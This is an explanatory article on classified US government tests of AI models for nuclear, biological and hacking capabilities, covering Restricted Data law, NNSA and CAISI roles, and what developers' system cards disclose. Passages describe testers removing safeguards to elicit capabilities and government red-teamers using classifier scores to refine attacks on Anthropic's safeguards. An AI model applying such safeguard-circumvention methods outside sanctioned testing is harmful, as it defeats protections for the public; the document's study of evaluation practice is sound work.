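# What the public is told about classified tests of AI models, and who can check it

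## Why some tests of AI models are secret, and who runs them

Since 2024, specialists in the United States government have tested commercial AI models to learn whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon or cause harm on a similar scale. They do part of this work in secret, on computers authorized to hold state secrets. A classified evaluation is an AI model test whose questions, methods or results are secret by law. The public usually gets a public verdict, a brief statement, mostly without numbers, in which the model's developer or the government reports the result. Developers tend to put theirs in a system card, a report published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards.

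### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

Companies and outside researchers run much the same kind of tests openly, and call them dangerous-capability evaluations. The models tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, a good deal of it scientific, and the testers want to know how much of what the models have learned a malicious user could use.

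The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers. Testers count how many the model gets right and compare its score with that of an earlier model or of human experts. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but a model can pass an exam in a subject and still be little help to somebody whose project has stalled. Expert red teaming comes closer to measuring that help. A specialist plays the attacker, talks with the model for hours, and changes approach when it refuses or gets something wrong. Red teaming turns up things that no fixed list of questions would, but the result is one person's judgement, and another expert might have reached a different one. A human uplift trial measures the help directly. Testers give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and see how much further the people with the model get. Such trials are slow and expensive,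 and for nuclear weapons the task can only be a stand-in for the real one.

Commercial models decline many dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model knows. Testers therefore use prompts, tools and removed safeguards to bring out what a model can do, a process called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that developers frequently give the US government's civilian testing unit models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. Tests of these versions show what the model knows. To find out what an ordinary user could get from the public version, testers must separately attack its safeguards. When government red-teamers did this with Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic showed them the scores from its classifiers, the programs that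 flag harmful conversations, so that they could refine their next attempts. The two sides were in touch daily during critical phases.

Developers then use thresholds to interpret a result. These are levels of capability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's, called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), applies to models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. How much help is significant is a matter of judgement. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it cited better results than Claude Sonnet 3.7's on some proxy tasks, which stand in for real weapons work, and reports from outside red-teamers that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tested before. It also called evaluations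 of this kind "inherently challenging". Nuclear weapons add a further difficulty, because a private company employs few people who know the real answers and may not lawfully hold those answers without government permission.

### Two kinds of secret

Most American state secrets become secret when an authorized official judges that releasing the information would damage national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how bad the damage would be. The rules come from Executive Order 13526, which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives, supervises. ISOO (2026) restated in March how they apply to AI systems. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. If a chatbot describes a dangerous software flaw to a private user, the answer may be harmful, but that alone does not make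 it classified.

Some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone produces it, without an official having to review it first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls this information Restricted Data. It covers data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule applies equally to government laboratories, private companies and students. They give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 using only public sources, and whose work the government then classified.

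The doctrine that atomic-energy information is "born classified" is older than the Act. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, where all such information was secret from the start and officials gave little thought to the principles of releasing any of it until near the end of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how, even earlier and before the state required it, Leo Szilard and his fellow physicists held back results that might have helped Nazi Germany. Release still requires the Atomic Energy Commission (whose weapons duties have since passed to the Energy Department) to determine that publication carries no "undue risk to the common defense and security", under the statute reproduced in CounselStack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*. Information about how the weapons would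 be used, rather than how they work, mostly sits in a separate category called Formerly Restricted Data. *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), points out that this information is still secret despite the name.

Zhang and Henderson think a chatbot, like a student, could produce Restricted Data by accident. They rely on a 1979 case about an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer Howard Morland had put together for the magazine *The Progressive* from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government conceded that the pieces were public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication. A language model does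 roughly what Morland did when it combines scattered public facts to answer a technical question, so on this reading a good enough answer about weapon design would be secret as soon as it appeared on the screen. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, might also qualify as Restricted Data if anyone could download them and extract the information. If the model stays on the company's servers behind filters, perhaps only its outputs would.

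Still, the precedent is weak. The injunction does not bind other courts, and the government dropped the case later in 1979 after others had printed similar material. The Act also punishes a person for passing on Restricted Data only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge largely assumed there was "reason to believe" once the information had proved dangerous, and that AI companies have been warning about nuclear misuse of their own models for years. Mark and Scher, who treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research done outside government, warn that courts would presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless officials could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

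Testers can do without a court ruling on most of this. A government weapons specialist already works under the born-secret rule, and has every reason to treat a model's correct answer on weapon design as Restricted Data, even if the model worked it out from published physics. A test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge can therefore create secrets even if the test materials contained none. A test of hacking skill, by contrast, becomes secret only if an official decides to classify the test or its results.

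### Clearances, and why even a score can be secret

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. Each clearance covers information only up to a certain level, so someone with a Secret clearance may not read Top Secret files. The Energy Department has its own clearances for Restricted Data, called L and Q, and Q gives access to more sensitive material. Clearance holders must also have a need to know, meaning that their current work requires the particular information. An intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance is therefore not automatically entitled to see a nuclear laboratory's answer keys.

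Most people who build AI models have no security clearance, but some do. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories. It said its own researchers with clearances would review uses of the models and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

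When an AI model is tested on its knowledge of nuclear weapons, the questions, answers and scores can each be secret. A good question reveals what the tester knows, because asking about the step where amateurs go wrong identifies that step. A correct answer may be Restricted Data. Publicly marking an answer wrong also reveals information, because it lets others who were considering that answer rule it out.

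Scores can be sensitive too, because a breakdown by topic would show an adversary which model to consult and about what, and it might show where the government's own testing is thin. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, gives the same reason for keeping a test of hacking ability secret, arguing that adversaries with the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Her piece is critical, and she adds that developers without clearances may never learn how their own model did.

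This reasoning justifies withholding some numbers more than others. An overall percentage on a hundred undisclosed questions reveals far less than the questions themselves, and probably less than a table of scores by topic. Officials who withhold even the overall percentage are making a judgement about risk, and the Atomic Energy Act does not obviously require them to withhold it.

### The testers

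The people who know the right answers work for the national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA also works to keep such weapons out of other hands, and Wendin Smith, its official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for the agency when its AI testing became public. A national security memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024 formally directed NNSA to seek, within 120 days, the ability to test models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum called for infrastructure that could run both classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data where necessary, with automated question sets and an interface for human red-teamers.

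The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed in May 2026, under the terms in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, Edwards reported, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, and the new agreements allowed for work in classified environments. CAISI has also been the government's main public source of information on what models can do, but officials cut back that role in June 2026 by telling it to stop publishing its assessments. It continued to evaluate models internally, according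 to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

CAISI, which has the agreements with AI developers, chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The taskforce connects it with agencies that hold classified information. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set up the taskforce on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including its AI office and the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Their work covers nuclear and biological risks, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional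 military capabilities, and they share methods and run joint red-teaming exercises.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, and its interest in AI models mainly concerns hacking. *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, in The National Law Review, explains that an executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber ability. By August the NSA had a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, though the agency's deputy director would not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

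### How a test runs

Public accounts describe how a classified test begins fairly well, but how it ends much less well. Developers take part voluntarily, so a test starts with an agreement. The testers also get a copy of the model, often with its safeguards reduced or turned off.

The developer or its cloud provider then installs the copy of the model in a cloud accredited for classified work, because ISOO's notice forbids agency staff to enter classified information into any AI system connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. Staff therefore may not type a classified question into a public chatbot. Amazon has a long lead in this business. A partnership with the intelligence agencies in 2013 opened its cloud to classified material, and in the following years it won contracts ahead of rivals to hold classified and Top Secret data, according to The Philadelphia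 Inquirer (2026).

Systems are accredited for both a level of secrecy and a category of information, so a system approved for Top Secret intelligence does not automatically qualify for nuclear weapons data. NNSA (2026) did not announce the first cloud environment with enterprise-wide authorization to process Secret Restricted Data until June 2026. That environment was also built with Amazon. Narrower permissions for single projects could have existed earlier.

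Inside the secure environment, cleared specialists can run a prepared set of questions automatically and score the answers against a key. They can also red-team the model by hand, following up on whatever looks promising. A copy installed this way does not change when the developer updates the public version. Uncleared engineers at the company, who know the model best, cannot read the classified transcripts, so they may never find out if the testers fail to draw out its full abilities.

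The specialists then judge how much the model added to what a capable person could find without it, and they write up the result in a classified report. These last steps are the least documented part of the process. Public accounts do not cover how testers weigh a partly right answer or what they compare the model with. Only people with the clearance and the need to know can see the report. A developer may get a downgraded finding, which is a version from which officials have removed the secret parts.

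### The first known case

The earliest classified evaluation on public record involved Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The company disclosed the work that November in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had been red-teaming the model since April to see whether people could get dangerous nuclear information out of it. Anthropic said it believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in a Top Secret environment. That is plausible, but a company can't easily know what other firms may have done in secret.

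By the time the public heard of the test, Anthropic had already released a successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which NNSA was also to test in a pilot programme running through February 2025. Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In August 2025, it published details of a safeguard that grew out of the work. Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year, then drawn up a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed the company to see it.

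Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the partnership. Its August 2025 post says "last April", which the Axios report and the year of red teaming identify as April 2024. Its system cards say February 2024. An agreement in February and a first test in April would explain both dates, but that is a guess.

In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its ban on using it for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson did not distinguish between using Claude and testing it.

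## What developers' system cards say about classified tests

Most of what Anthropic has published about NNSA's tests in its system cards fits into one paragraph. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, is 213 pages long, and five sentences on page 170 cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

### The nuclear paragraph

Anthropic states that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. In a 2025 press release quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), it had explained that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that the risks are hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate. That explains why Anthropic can't test everything, but not quite why it runs no tests at all in this area, since OpenAI tested with nuclear questions in 2024 using only unclassified material.

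Anthropic writes that it has worked with NNSA since February 2024 to evaluate "our AI models", but does not name Claude Opus 4.6. Near the front of the card, Anthropic states that every evaluation concerns the final, publicly available version of the model unless otherwise specified. That rule does not apply to the nuclear paragraph, which describes a partnership and no particular evaluation. A later passage lists the outside bodies that tested Opus 4.6 before its release as CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. NNSA is not on the list, but it may have taken part through CAISI, which worked with other US agencies that Anthropic does not name. A reader therefore cannot tell whether NNSA had tested Opus 4.6 when the card came out.

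Anthropic writes, "We do not publish the results of these evaluations", but says they inform safety measures it develops with its government partner. The only such measure it has described publicly is a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. That figure measures the classifier, which could be just as accurate whether the model knew a great deal about bombs or almost nothing.

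Anthropic says in the card that NNSA, to protect sensitive nuclear information, gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance". "Metrics" suggests numbers, so Anthropic probably has a few figures that the public does not. Anthropic cites secrecy to explain why NNSA tells it so little, but does not explain why it publishes none of what it receives. An older version of its safety policy page promised to publish key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". That exception would cover the omission only if the high-level metrics are themselves sensitive, and NNSA had already reduced them to what it was willing to share with a private company. Unclassified information can still be unfit for release, so Anthropic may have no choice, but it does not say so in the card.

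Anthropic ends the paragraph by saying the partnership shows its commitment to "rigorous third-party testing", but the preceding sentences don't give readers enough information to judge how rigorous the testing is.

Anthropic does not say which version of which model NNSA tested, when the tests took place, or how many questions or hours of red teaming they involved. It also does not say whether NNSA had a version without safeguards, what score would have caused alarm, or how the model did. A reader would need these details to use the paragraph as evidence. The name of the first model tested and the year of red teaming became public by other routes.

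The missing threshold matters most. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety policy in force when it released Opus 4.6, set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one group. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross CBRN-4, the level at which a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. That conclusion covers nuclear weapons by definition, and a state programme is arguably the most realistic nuclear case. Yet all the evidence in Anthropic's summary of its CBRN results comes from biology. Anthropic says that a report on the model's capabilities went to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision, but it does not say whether the report included NNSA's metrics.

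### The biology pages of the same card

The biology results take up eleven pages. In one uplift trial, Anthropic split 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology into two groups, one with the model and one without, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write a report on a new biological workflow. The group with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic had decided in advance that it would be worried if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants succeeded completely. The experts who marked the reports did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

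In another trial, experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a virus that is hard to reconstruct, and graders counted the critical failures, out of 18 possible. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, compared with 5.6 for those using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so the newer model looked slightly less helpful. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.6 group had three days, while the Opus 4.5 group had four.

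The Opus 4.6 system card also discloses that Anthropic loosened one of its warning thresholds. In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 failures as the warning sign. For this card it lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts, so a model now has to help considerably more before it triggers the warning. Anthropic argues that the new figure better reflects the trouble people have in turning a written protocol into laboratory work. Opus 4.6 would not have triggered the warning under either threshold, but outsiders can see the change and argue about it. They would have no way of knowing if NNSA changed what it counts as a worrying result.

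Published scores have also risen. On a set of virology questions where human experts average 22.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic concludes that its margin for ruling out the next danger level is narrowing. Readers can't tell from the card how large the margin for nuclear weapons is, or whether it is narrowing too.

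Anthropic discloses much less about the part of the biology testing that the government did. It reports that CAISI and other US agencies red-teamed Opus 4.6 over one week to see whether it could suggest accurate protocols and useful ideas to biology experts "in a national security context", but the passage includes no findings.

Anthropic describes CAISI's hacking tests in more detail. They also took place over one week, and CAISI had the model attempt hundreds of challenges alone and help human specialists with real tasks. The work used tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and individual sessions lasted several days. The tests uncovered a number of previously unknown software flaws, which CAISI committed to reporting to the software's maintainers. Anthropic again gives no scores, and does not say whether any of CAISI's work was classified.

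How much this card discloses depends more on who ran the test than on the weapon. It mostly gives thresholds and scores for tests run by Anthropic or a contractor such as the consultancy Deloitte, but no scores for tests run by the government. The hacking passage shows that a developer can publish the model's name, the length and rough size of a government test, and something about what it found without revealing any questions. The nuclear paragraph includes none of these details.

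### How the paragraph changed and when it disappeared

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published that May, has nearly the same nuclear paragraph. In the later version, Anthropic removed a repeated word and added a link to its post on the nuclear classifier. Nothing else of substance changed in nine months, so readers can't tell from the text how many new models, if any, NNSA tested in that time.

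The 2025 nuclear paragraph covers Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 without distinguishing between them, although Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards and Sonnet 4 under its ordinary ones. The biology results show why the safeguards differed. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic had judged that anything up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk, and it found Opus 4 too close to 2.8 to be sure the risk was acceptable. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic acknowledges that some CBRN thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, and says it shares its complete assessment with its outside testers.

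Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February, less than three weeks after the Opus 4.6 card came out. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. They no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy still lists "weapons development" among several fields in which automated research could threaten international security, but Anthropic writes that for now it will evaluate only AI research under the automated research threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also describes the weapons thresholds as chemical and biological.

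The first card under the new policy was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered in April to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The "CBRN evaluations" section was renamed "CB evaluations", and the table of contents no longer lists a heading on radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic had not specifically tested for chemical weapons risks in-house for Opus 4.6, but for Mythos Preview it added a red-teaming exercise on them with two experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, keeps the new arrangement, with no nuclear heading.

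Anthropic writes in the policy that it wants to concentrate on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, assesses all its models and likewise refers to a small number of "particularly salient" risks. These are reasons for keeping the list short, and they would apply equally well to a list that included nuclear weapons. The policy's introduction and table of thresholds do not explain why Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from the list.

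In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic explains to readers of its earlier cards what is different under the new policy. It covers the end of the old safety-level labels for thresholds, the greater weight on overall risk, and the new Risk Reports, but not the narrowing from four kinds of weapon to two. When Anthropic reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons a few weeks later, it printed the old and new versions side by side in the Opus 4.8 card and explained the change.

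Two explanations seem plausible, though both are guesses. Anthropic may consider its models much less dangerous for nuclear weapons than for biology, because a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply. Or it may have made the change because version 3.0 requires it to publish its reasoning about each risk on its list, which would be hard for a risk on which it receives only high-level metrics. The change also came in the same months as Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration, but the timing alone is no evidence of a link.

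The government may well have continued some nuclear testing. In the introduction to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic writes that it gave the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", for evaluation in areas that include CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and that it took the results into account in its overall risk assessment. But Anthropic doesn't name the organisations or separate nuclear results from biological ones, whereas it named NNSA in the February card. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated weapons tests of its own, because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview.

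Nuclear weapons do not seem to have returned as a threat model in Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. The report again had four threat models, of which ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) discusses misalignment, known chemical and biological weapons, and automated research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* found the most serious disclosure in a section on chemical and biological weapons.

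Dropping the nuclear threshold also affects safeguards. GovAI notes that under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic commits to keeping its stricter safeguards for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. The policy no longer has a nuclear threshold to trigger safeguards, so the nuclear classifier, if it is still running, depends on some other commitment. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. According to a footnote in the Mythos Preview card, that framework's definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable harm of more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars in damage. A nuclear weapon would clearly qualify, so nuclear risk may now fall under that framework.

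### Other developers

In its 2024 system card for o1, a model released that December, OpenAI published scores on nuclear and radiological questions that it had run itself. It said that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department. Anthropic had access to testers without that limitation but published no numerical results. A developer could publish its own scores and also use such testers.

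In April 2025, OpenAI gave nuclear risk a lower rank in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP. The framework had tracked CBRN weapons as one category, with levels of risk that determined what OpenAI could release. The revised version tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It moves nuclear and radiological risk to a list of research categories, which OpenAI studies without holding models to a formal threshold. Anthropic also narrowed its formal weapons category to chemistry and biology, ten months later.

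The policies that the other large developers published in 2025 divide in a similar way. Google, Microsoft and Amazon set thresholds that cover CBRN weapons as a group, while Meta limited its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological ones. Setting a threshold does not show that a company ran a test. xAI's card for its Grok 4 model, from August 2025, includes benchmark scores for biology, chemistry and hacking. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no testing agreements with CAISI until May 2026, so their 2025 documents could not have reported tests under such agreements.

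| Developer | Model | Date of card | Tester named | What the card discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | OpenAI itself | Scores on unclassified nuclear questions, and a statement that it used no classified information |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | NNSA | A partnership since February 2024; no nuclear results |
| xAI | Grok 4 | August 2025 | xAI itself | Scores for biology, chemistry and hacking |
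| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (nuclear) | February 2026 | NNSA | The same as in May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (biology, government test) | February 2026 | CAISI, with unnamed agencies | One-week window and the question under test; no finding |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (hacking, government test) | February 2026 | CAISI, with unnamed agencies | One-week window, hundreds of challenges, new software flaws found; no scores |
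| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Unnamed government organisations | CBRN among the areas tested; no nuclear heading |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No government body in the weapons section | Biology scores; no nuclear heading |

### Measured against a reporting standard

In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It has six headings: why the test is relevant to a threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, what baseline they compared it with, and how they interpreted the result. Each heading has more detailed criteria under it, so a comparison by heading alone is rough. STREAM was not written for tests of nuclear risk, though none of the six headings is specific to biology.

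The table applies them to three passages from the Opus 4.6 card.

| STREAM heading | Nuclear paragraph (NNSA) | Hacking tests (CAISI) | Virus protocol trial (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Partly: names the type of risk | Partly: names the abilities under test, no threshold | Mostly: ability, threshold and reasons |
| Construction and scoring | Nothing | Partly: hundreds of challenges | Partly: Deloitte's scoring guide, but not the number of participants |
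| Elicitation | Nothing | Partly: model, length and amount of use | Mostly: an earlier version without safeguards |
| Performance | Nothing | Partly: software flaws found, no scores | Yes: average scores and failures |
| Baseline | Nothing | Nothing | Yes: a control group and earlier models |
| Interpretation | Nothing | Nothing specific to CAISI's results | Yes: the result falls short of the threshold |

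The nuclear paragraph gets partial credit under one of six headings. Anthropic could fairly object that nobody can report the questions and answer key of a classified test the way they would for a biology trial. The objection is weaker for the model's name, the month of the test, the approximate number of questions and whether the testers had removed the safeguards. Anthropic published several such details about CAISI's hacking tests in the same card. Neither it nor NNSA has publicly explained why the nuclear tests should be different.

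## What governments say about classified tests

The United States government publishes no regular account of its classified tests of AI models. Readers have to piece one together from a total in a press release, a few full reports on Chinese models, the text of an executive order, and remarks by officials, some of them anonymous.

### Completed evaluations and published ones

On 5 May 2026, CAISI said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It did not claim to have published them. It could hardly have published its evaluations of unreleased models, since developers share those models in confidence.

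Within weeks, some accounts were describing completed evaluations as published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an online log of government actions, credits CAISI with publishing more than 40 evaluations that gave everyone a shared baseline. This greatly overstates what the public lost when officials told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026.

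The center published at least five evaluations of named models or groups of models while it was called CAISI, from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026.

| Model | Developer | Date | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | Published 30 September 2025 | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Evaluated November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model when it came out |
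| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Published 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading models |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Public by July 2026 | Blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models used for comparison |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK AI Security Institute) | Moonshot AI | After the model's release on 16 July 2026 | The best open model at hacking, but well behind the leading US models |

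In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, the center also published two joint reports with its British counterpart, one on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. That brings its public reports to seven, five of which came out before CAISI announced how many evaluations it had completed. So at best about one completed evaluation in eight had led to a public report. The real share may be lower, because CAISI was counting evaluations under its agreements with developers, and it probably had no such agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. It also did not explain what counts as one evaluation, so three rounds of tests on one model could be one evaluation or three.

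Most of the other updates that NIST lists for CAISI up to June 2026 are agreements and guidance, such as a memorandum with the General Services Administration on testing AI models that federal agencies might buy.

All five reports in the table concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. CAISI can test these models without permission and owes their developers no confidentiality. A report that a Chinese model is behind or unsafe also suits American trade policy. CAISI has published least about the American models that government specialists tested before release.

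### What a full report contains

The Kimi K3 report shows how much a government can choose to disclose about a dangerous capability. CAISI and the UK institute tested the model's ability to write exploits, code that uses a software flaw to attack a system. They used ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in which the model must build a working exploit for a known flaw, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

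ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, meaning it was never able to run any program the attacker chooses on the target machine. Leading US models did so in 20 tasks. CAISI published 95% confidence intervals with the scores, so readers can see how much of a gap could be due to chance.

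The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, in steps ending with data theft. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the difference between 17 and 28.5 is bigger than it looks. The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

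Readers can dispute nearly all of this because the method and result are stated. They might argue that ExploitBench is a poor proxy for real attacks, or that starting inside the network makes the simulation too easy. The one-paragraph verdicts on nuclear tests don't give enough detail for arguments like these.

The report is also hard to reconcile with one reason for keeping scores secret, that they would show an adversary which model to consult. CAISI and its British counterpart publicly identified the freely available model that was best at hacking and said it would not refuse. The agencies could reply that any competent attacker would have learned this within days by downloading Kimi K3, and that the ExploitBench tasks came from a university, not a classified file. Both replies are fair, but they do little to justify keeping a closed American model's scores secret, because attackers can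 pay for access and compare those models too.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The officials described this as a pause while agencies carried out the president's new executive order on AI. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing the results with other agencies.

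The administration did not give a reason on the record. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the paper that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", which did not answer its question.

Concern about Mythos does not fully explain stopping CAISI's public reports. The recent ones were about Chinese models weaker than the American ones, and stopping them does nothing to keep Mythos out of the wrong hands. Stopping the reports would make more sense as a precaution against a future report on Mythos itself. Bureaucratic rivalry is another possible explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and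 Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that month.

Opposition also came from the president's own party. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd supported the executive order and praised the NSA's expertise, but he argued that public reports help other researchers build better tests and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

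It is harder to establish whether the instruction still holds than whether officials gave it. The Kimi K3 report came out at least five weeks after the Journal's story, so either the halt was never total or someone made an exception. By early August officials had finished the testing framework that the executive order called for, which might have ended a pause tied to carrying out the order. No official seems to have announced an end to the pause. In August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in early November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still said the center had "stopped publishing its research".

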